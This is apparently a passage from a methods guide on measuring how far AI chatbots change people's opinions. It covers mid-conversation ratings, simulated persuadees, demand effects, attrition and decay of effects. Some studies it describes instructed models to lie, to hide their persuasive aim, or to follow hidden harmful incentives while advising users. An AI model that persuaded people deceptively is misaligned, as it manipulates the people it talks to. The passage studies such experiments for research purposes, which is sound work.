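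Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover between rounds and average the rounds if the test finds nothing. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this test can miss carryover. They took data from one of Clifford and colleagues' studies, in which people rated spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. They then added an artificial carryover effect by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. The test still found no significant carryover. Liu and Zhang favour within-subject designs, but only where researchers can argue from the subject matter that carryover is about equal in both orders. Researchers can seldom make that argument when they hope to change people's minds lastingly.

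### Ratings during the conversation

Ratings taken before and after a conversation show how much a person's opinion changed overall, but not how it changed along the way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace, a system that also collects ratings during the conversation. They recruited 255 people in the United States, and each discussed one claim with OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from the model and again at the end. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to argue only for its assigned side and allowed it to lie.

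Some participants discussed stock debating claims, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and others discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. A third group spoke to the model aloud. All three groups moved significantly further in the model's direction than a control group, who rated a debating claim while chatting about something else. This comparison is weaker than the standard experiment because the control group had only nine people. Moore and colleagues also filled some groups by quota at different times, so they advise caution in comparing them.

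The rule for choosing the persuader's side also makes the control group especially important. GPT-5 supported the claim if the participant's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise. This gives everyone at least 50 points of room to move, but it means that regression to the mean always looks like persuasion. If the population average is 50 and the test-retest correlation is 0.8, someone at 30 would drift up to 34 and someone at 70 would drift down to 66, and each shift would count as 4 points of persuasion. Ratings taken minutes apart probably correlate more strongly than that, so the real drift may be smaller, but nine people are too few to estimate it precisely.

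Another 84 people all discussed the claim about social media. Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters with similar opinion trajectories. The 44 people in the first cluster barely moved, finishing on average about 4 points closer to the model's position, while the 40 in the second finished about 44 points closer. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither cluster well. People in the second cluster moved early, then drifted part of the way back before settling.

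Ratings taken only before and after a conversation miss how opinion changed in between. Suppose two people's ratings both go from 30 to 44, one through 35, 38 and 42 and the other through 55, 50 and 46. The first person was still moving towards the persuader's position when the conversation ended, while the second was moving away from it. A researcher might reasonably expect their ratings to differ a week later, but would need a follow-up survey to find out. Researchers can also use the intermediate ratings to find places in the transcript where an argument may have worked or backfired.

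They do not prove that a particular message caused the change, because the model writes each message in reply to what the participant has said. In the ordinary text conversations about debating claims, people moved less when GPT-5 appealed more to its own credibility. Such appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them more when people resisted. The clusters also do not prove that there are two kinds of people, because the researchers set the algorithm to produce two groups, and it would have done so even if people varied smoothly from stubborn to persuadable. Moore and colleagues say that the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that they need more data to distinguish subtler patterns.

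### Does repeated questioning change the answers?

Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to settle on a stable answer. A participant who has just typed 55 may be reluctant to type 40 a minute later. She may also read each message more critically because she knows a question will follow.

A control group that answers the same running questions solves part of this. If the questions alone move everyone by 3 points, subtracting the control group's change removes those points. But a control group can't reveal whether the questions alter how people respond to arguments, because its members hear no arguments on the issue. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the running questions as well as the persuasion. Suppose the treatment effect were 12 points among people asked only at the beginning and end, and 9 among people asked after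 every message. The running questions would then have reduced the effect by 3 points. Moore and colleagues' design didn't allow this comparison. Jordan and colleagues found a small reduction from repeated ratings, so a larger one from constant questioning is plausible, but its size can't be inferred from their results.

Researchers can also track persuasion without asking participants anything. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) does this across the turns of a conversation using linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. Probes can process large collections of transcripts with little computation and cannot disturb the participant. But their output depends on what the participant typed, so a polite "good point" could be misclassified as persuasion, just as a human reader could misread it.

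### Replacing the participant with a simulation

Researchers can also simulate people instead of questioning them. They usually tell a language model to play the person being persuaded. Moore and colleagues instead built a simulated person whose opinions are stored in a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims with probabilities attached. For example, a higher probability that short videos reduce attention span can raise the probability that social media are making people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments and estimates how strongly each bears on each claim. A program then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that reflects them.

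The update changes the odds of a claim, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. An argument in favour multiplies the odds by 1 + *fu*, where *f* is the argument's force and relevance and *u*, between 0 and 1, is how clearly it supports the claim. If *f* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2, which raises a probability of 30 per cent to about 34 per cent. An argument against divides the odds by 1 + *fu*. The simulated persuadee's opinion therefore can't jump just because a language model wrote "you've convinced me".

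Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Two ordinary language-model persuadees moved further on average in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network version moved less in response to repetition than to the arguments. In one case, an ordinary simulated persuadee moved by 89 points out of 100 in response to repetition but by less than 1 point in response to GPT-5. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, including several leading models, repetition came first or second against the ordinary persuadees and last against the network.

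The evidence that the network resembles real people is weaker. A language model that graded conversations for human-likeness gave it 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary persuadees, but this is again an outside observer's judgement. Moore and colleagues also started each simulation from a real participant's opinions and compared where it ended with the results of people who had started out similarly. In this comparison, which they call a pilot result, the network's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.145 for both ordinary persuadees. Bare repetition was the least effective approach against the network, which is plausible but unconfirmed because they never tried it on human participants. Ranking models by how far they move a simulated persuadee may therefore tell a developer mostly about the simulation.

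## How can a real change be told from an answer given to please?

Human participants know they are in a study and may report agreement they do not feel. Random assignment does not prevent the resulting bias. In the rent control experiment, everyone who argued with the chatbot could see which side it took and could probably guess what the researchers were testing, while the people who chatted about dogs and cats had no such hints. If everyone in the treated group added 5 points to the second rating out of courtesy, the estimated treatment effect would be 5 points too high. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

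### Motives for an insincere answer

Participants can have several motives for answering insincerely, though people often call all such answers demand effects. Some of these motives shrink the measured result instead of inflating it. A demand effect arises because the participant guesses what the study is testing. The usual worry is that she reports more agreement to be helpful, but she could also report less if she resents the experiment or thinks the researchers hope to show that people resist manipulation.

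After a pleasant ten-minute conversation, a participant may raise her rating a little out of politeness to the persuader, even if she knows it is a program with no feelings to hurt. Convincing her that the researchers have no favourite result would not remove this politeness, because it isn't directed at them. Some deltas are probably given out of politeness too.

The wish to appear consistent leads people to under-report how much their beliefs have changed. Someone whose belief has moved from 30 to 44 may type 35, which may partly explain why Jordan and colleagues found slightly smaller effects with repeated ratings.

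Some survey answers express party loyalty rather than belief. A voter who thinks the economy grew under a president she dislikes may still say that it shrank. Political scientists call this cheerleading or expressive responding. It can hide a real change or create the appearance of one, because a chatbot may change the voter's private belief while she keeps giving the partisan answer, or persuade her to stop giving that answer without changing her belief.

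Suppose the estimated effect is 12 points. It could be 9 points of real change plus 5 of politeness, minus 2 for consistency, or it could be 15 points of real change minus 3 for consistency. The ratings are the same either way, so researchers have to change the experiment to tell the two cases apart.

### Telling participants what the researchers expect

Researchers can test how far participants will change their answers to please by telling some that they expect high answers and others that they expect low ones. The economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth set out this method in 2018 in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. If participants are eager to please, the two groups' answers move apart. The average honest answer should lie between the two groups' averages, provided that the hints influence participants at least as strongly as their own guesses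 about what the researchers expect would have.

The three economists tried this on 11 standard tasks. When they only stated what they expected, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they told participants that answering high or low would be doing them a favour, the gap was about 0.6. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those gaps are about 3 points and 15 points. A mild hint is therefore too weak to explain a 12-point effect, but an open request for a favour could explain it. Ten minutes of argument from a chatbot probably falls in between, because the wanted answer is obvious but nobody asks for it as a favour.

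In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. Knowing the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their answers in that direction.

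These results are reassuring for short online surveys, where people read a paragraph and answer, but they are harder to apply to chatbot experiments, where participants may already have guessed the hypothesis. If they have, telling them the hypothesis won't change the effect, whether or not they were acting on their guess. Researchers can address this by telling some participants the opposite, for instance that the researchers expect the chatbot to fail. If the effect stays at 12 points even in that group, a wish to help the researchers is a poor explanation for it. Politeness towards the chatbot could still account for part of it, because participants are still talking to the same chatbot.

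### Telling participants what the chatbot wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labelling chatbots reduces persuasion, shortly before the European Union's rules on such labels took effect in August 2026. In the experiment, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 60 policy issues, chosen because an earlier experiment had found fairly large effects on them, with a chatbot that argued for a set position. All participants used the same chatbot, which was presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

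One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the notice alone, and 6.3 points with the notice and instructions. Adding the instructions to the notice thus cut the shift by 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

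The AI notice probably had no effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 per cent of those who saw no notice wrongly remembered seeing one.

The effect of the fuller disclosure seems at first to count against demand effects. If people reported agreement because they had worked out that the study was about persuasion, disclosing the persuasion more fully should have increased agreement, but it reduced it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the drop with the idea of persuasion knowledge from communication research, which holds that people examine a message more critically when they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Participants who had read the instructions were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, reported arguing back more in their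 heads, and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

The drop has other possible explanations, though, including insincere answers. A participant who has just read that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim may be embarrassed to admit that it persuaded her. Her opinion might move from 30 to 44 while she guardedly reports 36. The disclosure would then have changed what she was willing to say without changing her opinion.

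Politeness could also produce this pattern. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point thermometer. If some of the original 12.6 points were courtesy towards a pleasant conversation partner, people may have withdrawn that courtesy after reading the instructions. The disclosure may also have changed what participants thought the researchers wanted. Someone who reads that a chatbot had secret orders could easily conclude that the study is about resisting manipulation, and then resist to please the researchers.

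The reports of arguing back do little to decide between these explanations, because participants gave them after their second attitude rating. A person who has just reported a small change may describe herself as having been critical to be consistent. Behaviour during the chat is slightly more informative. The forewarned participants wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not simply stop paying attention. If researchers found in the transcripts that the forewarned participants also raised more objections, that would be better evidence of real resistance, since the objections came before the rating.

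Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result therefore makes the simplest demand explanation unlikely, but we can't tell from it how much of the 12.6 points was sincere. The disclosure may well have reduced real persuasion too, so we can't assume that the 6.3 points that remained with it were sincere and the rest were given to please. The experiment also had no control conversation, so part of each figure may not be persuasion.

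A follow-up could separate the explanations by independently varying whether participants learn the chatbot's aim and whether they are told that the researchers expect people to give way or to resist. If the stated expectation made no difference, it would be hard to attribute the drop to participants trying to please the researchers.

### Hiding the purpose

Other researchers try to stop participants from guessing what a study is testing. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or well-meaning. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a statement related to their question. For example, a participant who asked whether she should start investing rated how much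 she believed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are high-risk.

The team began the study with distractor questions to reduce the risk that people would answer just to comply. Afterwards, it asked participants to evaluate the chatbot and describe in their own words what had influenced their thinking, so that researchers could compare these accounts with the ratings. At the end, it told everyone about the hidden incentives.

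The advice setting probably hides the purpose better than the distractors do, because a participant who thinks she is getting help with her savings does not see the model as an opponent to whom she could politely concede. But she has rated a statement about risky investments, discussed investing at length and then met the same statement again. Many people will notice the connection, even if they do not guess that the model was steering them. The written reflections can expose an inconsistency, for example if someone's rating moves by 20 points but she writes that the conversation told her nothing new. They are less useful for detecting a participant who is determined to please, since she can write her reflection to please as well.

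A milder kind of concealment is common in political experiments. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published exchange between his team and the referees of a 2025 *Nature* article, Rand describes what the team told participants before a chatbot argued for a candidate in a national election. The team said that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that responses were confidential, and it asked participants to be open and honest. These instructions give people permission to disagree, which should make them less likely to agree out of politeness. But the instructions can't hide the purpose for long, because the chatbot starts praising a candidate and the survey then asks about that candidate.

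Comparing an experiment that hides its purpose with one that announces it is also not a valid way to estimate demand effects. Hiding the purpose removes a reason to agree insincerely, but people who do not know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them also have less reason to be on guard, and may be easier to persuade. The hidden version could therefore produce a larger effect even if participants in the open version were trying to please.

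### Paying for accurate answers

Where a question has a correct answer, researchers can pay people for getting it right, so that answering insincerely can lose them money. In the classic study of answers given to show party loyalty, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as whether the deficit rose while Bill Clinton was president. When they offered small payments for correct answers, the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", it shrank by about 80 per cent.

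So most of the original gap did not reflect firm beliefs. Some people knew the correct answer but gave the partisan one, and many others did not know and guessed in their party's favour. If researchers asked such questions without payment before and after a chatbot conversation, they would be measuring changes in guesses and knowingly partisan answers as well as in beliefs. Payment also has a weakness, because a participant who distrusts official statistics may earn the money by giving the answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct, rather than the one she believes.

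Payment can work for degrees of belief as well as for right and wrong answers. Suppose the voter has to report the probability that building permits in her city will fall next year. Researchers could pay her according to a quadratic scoring rule:

payment = *M*[1 − (*o* − *r*)²]

Here *M* is the largest possible prize, *r* is the probability she reports, and *o* is 1 if permits fall and 0 if they don't. If her real belief is *p*, her average payment will be:

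expected payment = *M*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

She can influence only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. If she cares only about the money and is indifferent to risk, she does best by answering honestly.

But small lies cost little under this formula. Suppose the prize is £10 and she believes that the probability is 30 per cent. If she reports 44 per cent to please the chatbot, she loses £10 × 0.14², or about 20 pence, on average. Reporting 70 per cent would cost her £1.60. Payment therefore deters large lies much better than the small, polite ones that worry persuasion researchers, and a 14-point shift under this rule could still be politeness.

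### A quiz with a persuasive partner

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, used payment because they considered self-reported attitudes and intentions prone to large measurement errors. They recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to act as persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest exchanged messages with a human persuader or Claude Sonnet 3.5, and were told only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

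For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as a question that asked whether the Incan or the non-existent "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day. Not even the researchers knew the answers to the forecasts, so a participant could not earn the bonus by guessing which answer the researchers thought was correct.

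Claude got people to choose its assigned answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. People's accuracy and earnings rose when it steered them towards right answers and fell when it steered them towards wrong ones. People who earn less by following bad advice are probably not following it to please, so their choices are much stronger evidence of a real change than a rating with no money at stake.

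Still, participants had more to lose by switching out of politeness on some questions than on others. Someone who is 90 per cent sure and switches to please her partner cuts her chance of being right from 90 per cent to 10, while someone who has no idea loses nothing. The £10 bonuses, worth twice the basic fee, also went to the most accurate quiz takers, so a participant who thought she couldn't finish near the top had little reason to stick to any one answer.

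Even a sincere switch between two answers can reflect only a small change of belief, just as crossing the midpoint of a scale can. Schoenegger and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer, which helps to distinguish small changes from large ones.

Researchers can't pay people for accurate values, because there is no correct level of support for rent control. If they paid for a particular rating, they would only be buying that rating. They can, however, pay for accurate beliefs about a policy's consequences, such as the number of building permits. If a chatbot changes those beliefs when money is at stake, at least some of that change is probably sincere. The change in attitude may still be insincere, because a voter may honestly come to think that rent control won't reduce building but raise her support mainly to be agreeable.

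### Facts and charity money at debating competitions

Even if values have no correct answers, researchers can see whether people put money behind them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, report both kinds of measure from four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion, and the economists wanted to know whether debaters came to believe the side they had to defend. No chatbot was involved, and nobody was trying to change the debaters' minds.

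The economists asked 473 debaters factual questions related to the motions, with a reward for accuracy, and asked how confident they were in the motion itself. They also had them divide money between a charity aligned with the motion and one aligned with the opposing side. Shortly before the debates, the factual answers of debaters who had to argue for a motion were about 7 points more favourable to it, on a 100-point scale, than the answers of those who had to argue against it. The difference was about 5 points after the debates. At the online competitions, the economists asked the factual questions again on the second day, and the difference was about 4 points.

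The assigned side had much less effect on how debaters divided the charity money. They chose among nine divisions, which the economists scored from −4 to 4. The assigned side shifted the choice by about 0.1 of a step before the debates, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.2 of a step afterwards, roughly twice the standard error.

This may mean that debaters adjust their view of the facts more readily than their values, but the choices on offer also made small changes in attitude hard to see. An even split gave each charity €5. The next option gave €5.90 to one and €3.70 to the other, so a debater had to take €1.30 from one charity to give the other 90 cents. That makes sense only if she thinks a euro does at least 1.4 times as much good at the charity she favours. A debater who went from indifference to slightly preferring one charity would have had no reason to move any money.

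Schwardmann and colleagues also checked for demand effects. They wrote that de Quidt's method was not feasible in a field experiment of this kind, so they asked debaters in the final survey what they thought the research was trying to show. Of the 401 who answered, 75 (18.7 per cent) guessed the main hypothesis. Excluding them left the difference in factual beliefs before the debates almost unchanged, at 6.9 points. The difference after the debates was somewhat smaller, at 3.9 points, but still clearly above zero.

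Chatbot researchers could easily copy this check, but it has limits. It did not exclude another 24 per cent of those who answered, who wrote that the research was about views changing through debate. That is close enough to the hypothesis to prompt an answer meant to help the researchers. Participants may also act on a vague sense of what the researchers want without being able to put it into words, or may work out the hypothesis only when asked. In a chatbot experiment, almost everyone might guess correctly, which would leave too few people to analyse.

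### From answers to votes

Several of the *Nature* referees pressed for evidence beyond attitude ratings. None mentioned demand effects by name, but one came close, observing that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded nothing tangible and asking about people who had actually switched sides. Rand and his co-authors replied that they had also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, and that these answers had shifted too. This helps because a forced choice doesn't allow a token two-point concession, but participants still gave these answers to the same researchers just after the conversation.

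Another referee noted that the study did not measure real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The team answered that it had only self-reports because it had debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting anyone's vote. That decision is hard to fault, but it means that researchers can ethically learn less about whether a chatbot changes votes when the election is more consequential.

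An earlier experiment with human participants, on this discussion's running example of rent control, came closer to measuring actual votes. Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2021), in *Changing Opinions and Votes with Peer-to-Peer Communication*, surveyed Californians in the week or so before a 2018 vote on a measure that would have let local governments expand rent control. They randomly invited about half of their participants to discuss the measure in online groups of up to five strangers. At least eleven days later, after the election, they asked all participants how they had voted. Their analysis covers 1,506 people who answered both surveys.

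Hüning and colleagues found no evidence that chatting made people more likely to change their minds. But among those who chatted, people who had intended to vote for the measure were more likely to report voting against it if their chat partners had made stronger arguments against it. Having more partners who shared their original view made people less likely to switch. The researchers suggest that these two influences may have cancelled each other out. The link between stronger arguments and switching is weaker evidence than the comparison between people who chatted and people who did not, because what people write in a chat depends partly on who they are replying to.

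Courtesy probably doesn't explain the switches. By the second survey, the strangers were gone, and the question was about a past vote and didn't mention their arguments. The persuader is also gone in any later survey, which is one reason researchers treat lasting effects as evidence against demand effects.

But the votes in the study are also self-reports, and because the ballot was secret, individual answers can't be checked. Among participants who said which way they had voted, about 55 per cent said they had supported the measure, compared with 41 per cent of California's voters. Another 14 per cent of participants declined to say. The sample may have been friendlier to rent control than the electorate, or some people may have misreported their vote. Those who had told the first survey that they would vote yes may have wanted to appear consistent in the second.

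### Why an action does not prove a belief

Researchers can directly observe some actions, such as signing a petition or giving money, but they can't be sure why someone acted. People sometimes sign petitions to get rid of whoever is asking. A donation is somewhat better evidence because the person gives up money, but people also give out of guilt or embarrassment, and giving away a bonus that the researchers handed over five minutes earlier may not feel like much of a loss.

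If the same change of mind produced both attitudes and actions, a chatbot's effect on one should help predict its effect on the other. Researchers had language models try to get people to sign petitions and donate, and found no correlation between the models' effects on attitudes and on behaviour. This is surprising because O'Keefe found that the message that changes attitudes more also tends to change behaviour more.

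Suppose one chatbot raises support for a cause by 12 points and the share of people who sign a petition by 5 percentage points, while another raises support by 4 points and the share who sign by 9 percentage points. A developer who tests only attitudes would call the first chatbot more persuasive, but a campaign that wanted signatures would do better with the second. If changes in attitude and behavior aren't correlated, the developer can't use the attitude test to decide which chatbot to worry about.

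The attitude changes could be real even if they don't correlate with changes in behavior. If the estimates are imprecise, random error will weaken any correlation between them. A sincere change can also be too small to affect what a person does, as the voter's was. And a chatbot can prompt people to act on views they already held, without changing their attitudes. For example, a supporter who had never heard of the petition may sign it as soon as someone mentions it.

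Researchers could learn more from actions by giving people a private chance to reverse them. For example, they could email everyone who signed a petition the next day with a link that removes their name, then compare how many people use it after the persuasive conversation and after the control conversation. Someone who signed only to please the chatbot would no longer have that reason to stay on the list. Some of these people wouldn't bother to remove their names, so the test would undercount them, but a large number of withdrawals would be hard to explain in any other way.

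## How is persistence measured after the conversation ends?

Giving people a day to withdraw a signature is already a small follow-up study. To find out whether a change of attitude lasts, researchers survey both groups again weeks or months later, usually with the same question. In the rent control experiment, say the treated group averages 37 a month after the conversation and the control group averages 33. The treatment effect was 44 − 32 = 12 points on the day and is now 37 − 33 = 4 points. Dividing the later effect by the immediate one gives the retention ratio:

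*R* = *τ*₁ / *τ*₀ = 4 / 12 = 1/3

Here *τ*₀ is the immediate effect and *τ*₁ is the effect at follow-up. The control group is 3 points above its starting point. A researcher who followed only the treated group would miss this, see a gain of 14 points shrink to 7, and wrongly conclude that half of the gain had lasted.

The ratio doesn't show how large the initial effect was. A second chatbot whose effect falls from 5 points to 3 retains 60 per cent, but its effect after a month is still smaller than the first chatbot's. Readers therefore need the initial and one-month effects as well as the ratio.

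### Using the same people for both effects

Some participants don't answer the second survey. If only 550 of the 1,000 return, the 4-point later effect describes those 550, while the 12-point immediate effect describes all 1,000. The participants who returned may have been harder to persuade, with an immediate effect of only 6 points. In that case, two thirds of the effect lasted among them, rather than the one third suggested by comparing 4 with 12. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recalculating the immediate effect from the first survey using only the participants who returned.

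Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, studied news reports instead of chatbots, but one of their results shows how unreliable the retention ratio can be. Some participants read MSNBC-branded articles in favour of breaking up large technology companies, and others read about grocery shopping. Right afterwards, the first group wanted to break up an average of 0.17 more companies, from a list of nine, than the second. A week later the difference was 0.24. Dividing the later difference by the earlier one gives a retention ratio of 1.4, but chance could easily explain the rise, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.03 to 0.31 for the first difference and from 0.05 to 0.44 for the second. Only 38 per cent of participants came back, and those who did may have responded more strongly from the start.

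A ratio inherits the uncertainty of both its parts. If the errors in the two effects are unrelated, its standard error is approximately:

SE(*R*) ≈ √(*s*₁² + *R*²*s*₀²) / *τ*₀

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the standard errors of the immediate and later effects. With 550 returners these might be 1.3 and 1.7 points. The retention ratio of one third would then have a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 62 per cent. In practice, the errors tend to go in the same direction because they come from the same people, which narrows the interval somewhat. The approximation fails when the immediate effect is close to zero, since dividing by a number that might be 0.5 or −0.5 can produce almost anything. In that case it is better not to report a ratio at all.

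### When people do not come back

If the same kinds of people drop out of both groups, the comparison remains fair even when few return, though it covers only people who answer follow-up surveys. Differential attrition, in which different kinds of people drop out of each group, is worse because it undoes the randomisation. Suppose the chatbot annoys firm opponents of rent control and they ignore the second invitation. Those who return from the treatment group will then favour rent control more, on average, than those who return from the control group, even if nobody's attitude has changed. A study in which 80 per cent return can therefore be more biased than one in which 40 per cent do.

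Researchers usually start by testing whether return rates differ between groups. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 82 per cent of participants completed a second survey at least four weeks after the first. Return rates did not differ significantly between groups, and returners did not differ significantly from dropouts in party, race, sex or education. These checks are useful, but groups with equal return rates can still lose different kinds of people. If 50 firm opponents leave the treated group and 50 supporters leave the control group, the rates match but the comparison is biased.

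A non-significant test is also weak evidence that there is no difference. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken AI conversations, lost about 29 per cent of its participants before the analysis. The test for differential attrition gave a *p*-value of 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it does little to rule out a difference between groups. The timing of the losses is more reassuring. Of the 254 people who dropped out, 107 never opened the web application and 92 opened it but never had a conversation, so at most 55 could have left because of something the AI said.

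Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used timing more systematically in their experiment on disclosure. They counted dropouts from the last page that all participants saw before some were shown a notice about the chatbot. From that page on, 6.3 per cent of the unlabelled group left, compared with about 8 per cent of each group that saw a notice. Of the 1,025 people who reached a notice, only five quit while it was on screen. Such records are harder to interpret for a follow-up a month later, because they don't show why someone ignored an email.

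### Reweighting the people who return

If researchers know what kinds of people failed to return, they can give more weight to similar people who did. Suppose half of the 500 treated participants said at the time that they enjoyed the conversation, and half said it irritated them. A month later, 200 of the 250 who enjoyed it return, with ratings 10 points above where they started. Only 100 of the 250 who were irritated return, with ratings 4 points above where they started. The returners gained 8 points on average, which is too high for the whole group because the irritated people are under-represented.

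Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each returner by 1 divided by the probability that someone like her returns. Of the people who enjoyed the conversation, 80 per cent returned, so each returner gets a weight of 1.25. Of the people who were irritated, 40 per cent returned, so each returner gets 2.5. The returners from each half now count as 250 people, and the average gain falls to 7 points.

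Weighting works only if the irritated people who returned resemble the irritated people who didn't, because it can't correct for a difference that nobody measured. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had reason to use weighting because they found some evidence in one of their follow-ups that returning was related both to the conversation people had been assigned and to what they believed just after it.

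### Bounds instead of a correction

A more cautious approach is to work out how large the bias could be. Lee (2008) developed a method for doing this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, which studied whether an American job training programme raised wages. Only people with jobs had wages to measure, and the programme itself affected who had a job. People who skip a follow-up survey pose the same problem.

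Suppose 300 of the 500 treated participants return (60 per cent) but only 250 of the 500 controls (50 per cent). The treated group then seems to contain extra returners, who came back only because of the persuasive conversation. Their share of the treated returners is:

(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.60 = 1/6

That makes 50 people out of 300. We can't tell which 50, so we try the two extremes. If they are the 50 with the highest ratings, averaging 67, removing them lowers the treated average from 37 to 31. The control average is 33, so the effect would be −2. If they are the 50 with the lowest ratings, averaging 7, removing them raises the treated average to 43 and the effect to 10. Ignoring sampling error, the true effect is between −2 and 10, so a gap of ten percentage points in return rates is enough to leave us unsure whether any of the effect lasted.

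Applying the same trimming to each person's change since the first survey often gives a narrower range, because changes usually vary less than ratings. For example, treated returners might gain 7 points on average, with the top sixth gaining 25 and the bottom sixth losing 11, while the controls gain 3. Trimming the top sixth then gives a lower bound of 0.4 points, and trimming the bottom sixth gives an upper bound of 7.6.

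Lee's method relies on random assignment and an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that the persuasive conversation may have led some additional people to return but did not stop anyone from returning. This is a strong assumption, because a chatbot might intrigue some people and irritate others. Lee notes that it cannot be tested with data on treatment, return and outcome alone. If return rates are equal, though, researchers can partly check it by comparing what the returners in each group were like at the start. The bounds also apply only to people who would have returned whichever group they were in.

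Without monotonicity, researchers can still bound the effect by filling in every missing rating with 0 or 100, first using the values least favourable to the treatment and then the most favourable. In the example, this gives a range from about −44 to 46 points, which is valid but too wide to be useful. Lee had the same problem. Four years after people applied to the programme, worst-case bounds on its wage effect ran from a 75 per cent fall to an 80 per cent rise, while his own method narrowed the range to between a 3.7 per cent fall and an 11.2 per cent rise.

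### The shape of the decline

Researchers often summarise fading with an exponential curve, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what is left in each period:

*τ*(*t*) = *τ*₀*e*^(−*kt*)

Here *t* is the time since the conversation and *k* is the rate of decay. The half-life, the time the effect takes to halve, is ln 2 / *k*, or about 0.69 / *k*. An effect that falls from 12 points to 4 in 30 days has a *k* of ln 3 / 30, or about 0.037 per day, and a half-life of about 19 days.

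This calculation assumes the exponential shape instead of testing it. Infinitely many curves pass through 12 points on the first day and 4 points on day 30. Three of them look like this:

| Curve | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 12 | 9.3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Straight line down to zero | 12 | 10.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast drop to a lasting 4 points | 12 | 5.6 | 4 | 4 |

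Someone who cares about an election three months away needs to know which curve is right, and the two measurements aren't enough to determine that. The third curve is plausible. Baum and colleagues cite earlier work on persuasion in which the effect fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. Exponential decay with a ten-day half-life would have left an eighth of the effect after 30 days. They also cite studies in which effects faded quickly, with little remaining.

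A second follow-up helps, but it gives researchers only three measurements. A curve defined by a starting point, a rate and a final level can usually fit three measurements exactly, so testing its shape requires a fourth. Researchers can randomly assign participants to different follow-up dates to avoid questioning them repeatedly.

### Why a small remaining effect needs a large study

An effect one third as large needs about nine times as many people to detect, because the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation divided by the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect with the usual test, a convenient approximation is:

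people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

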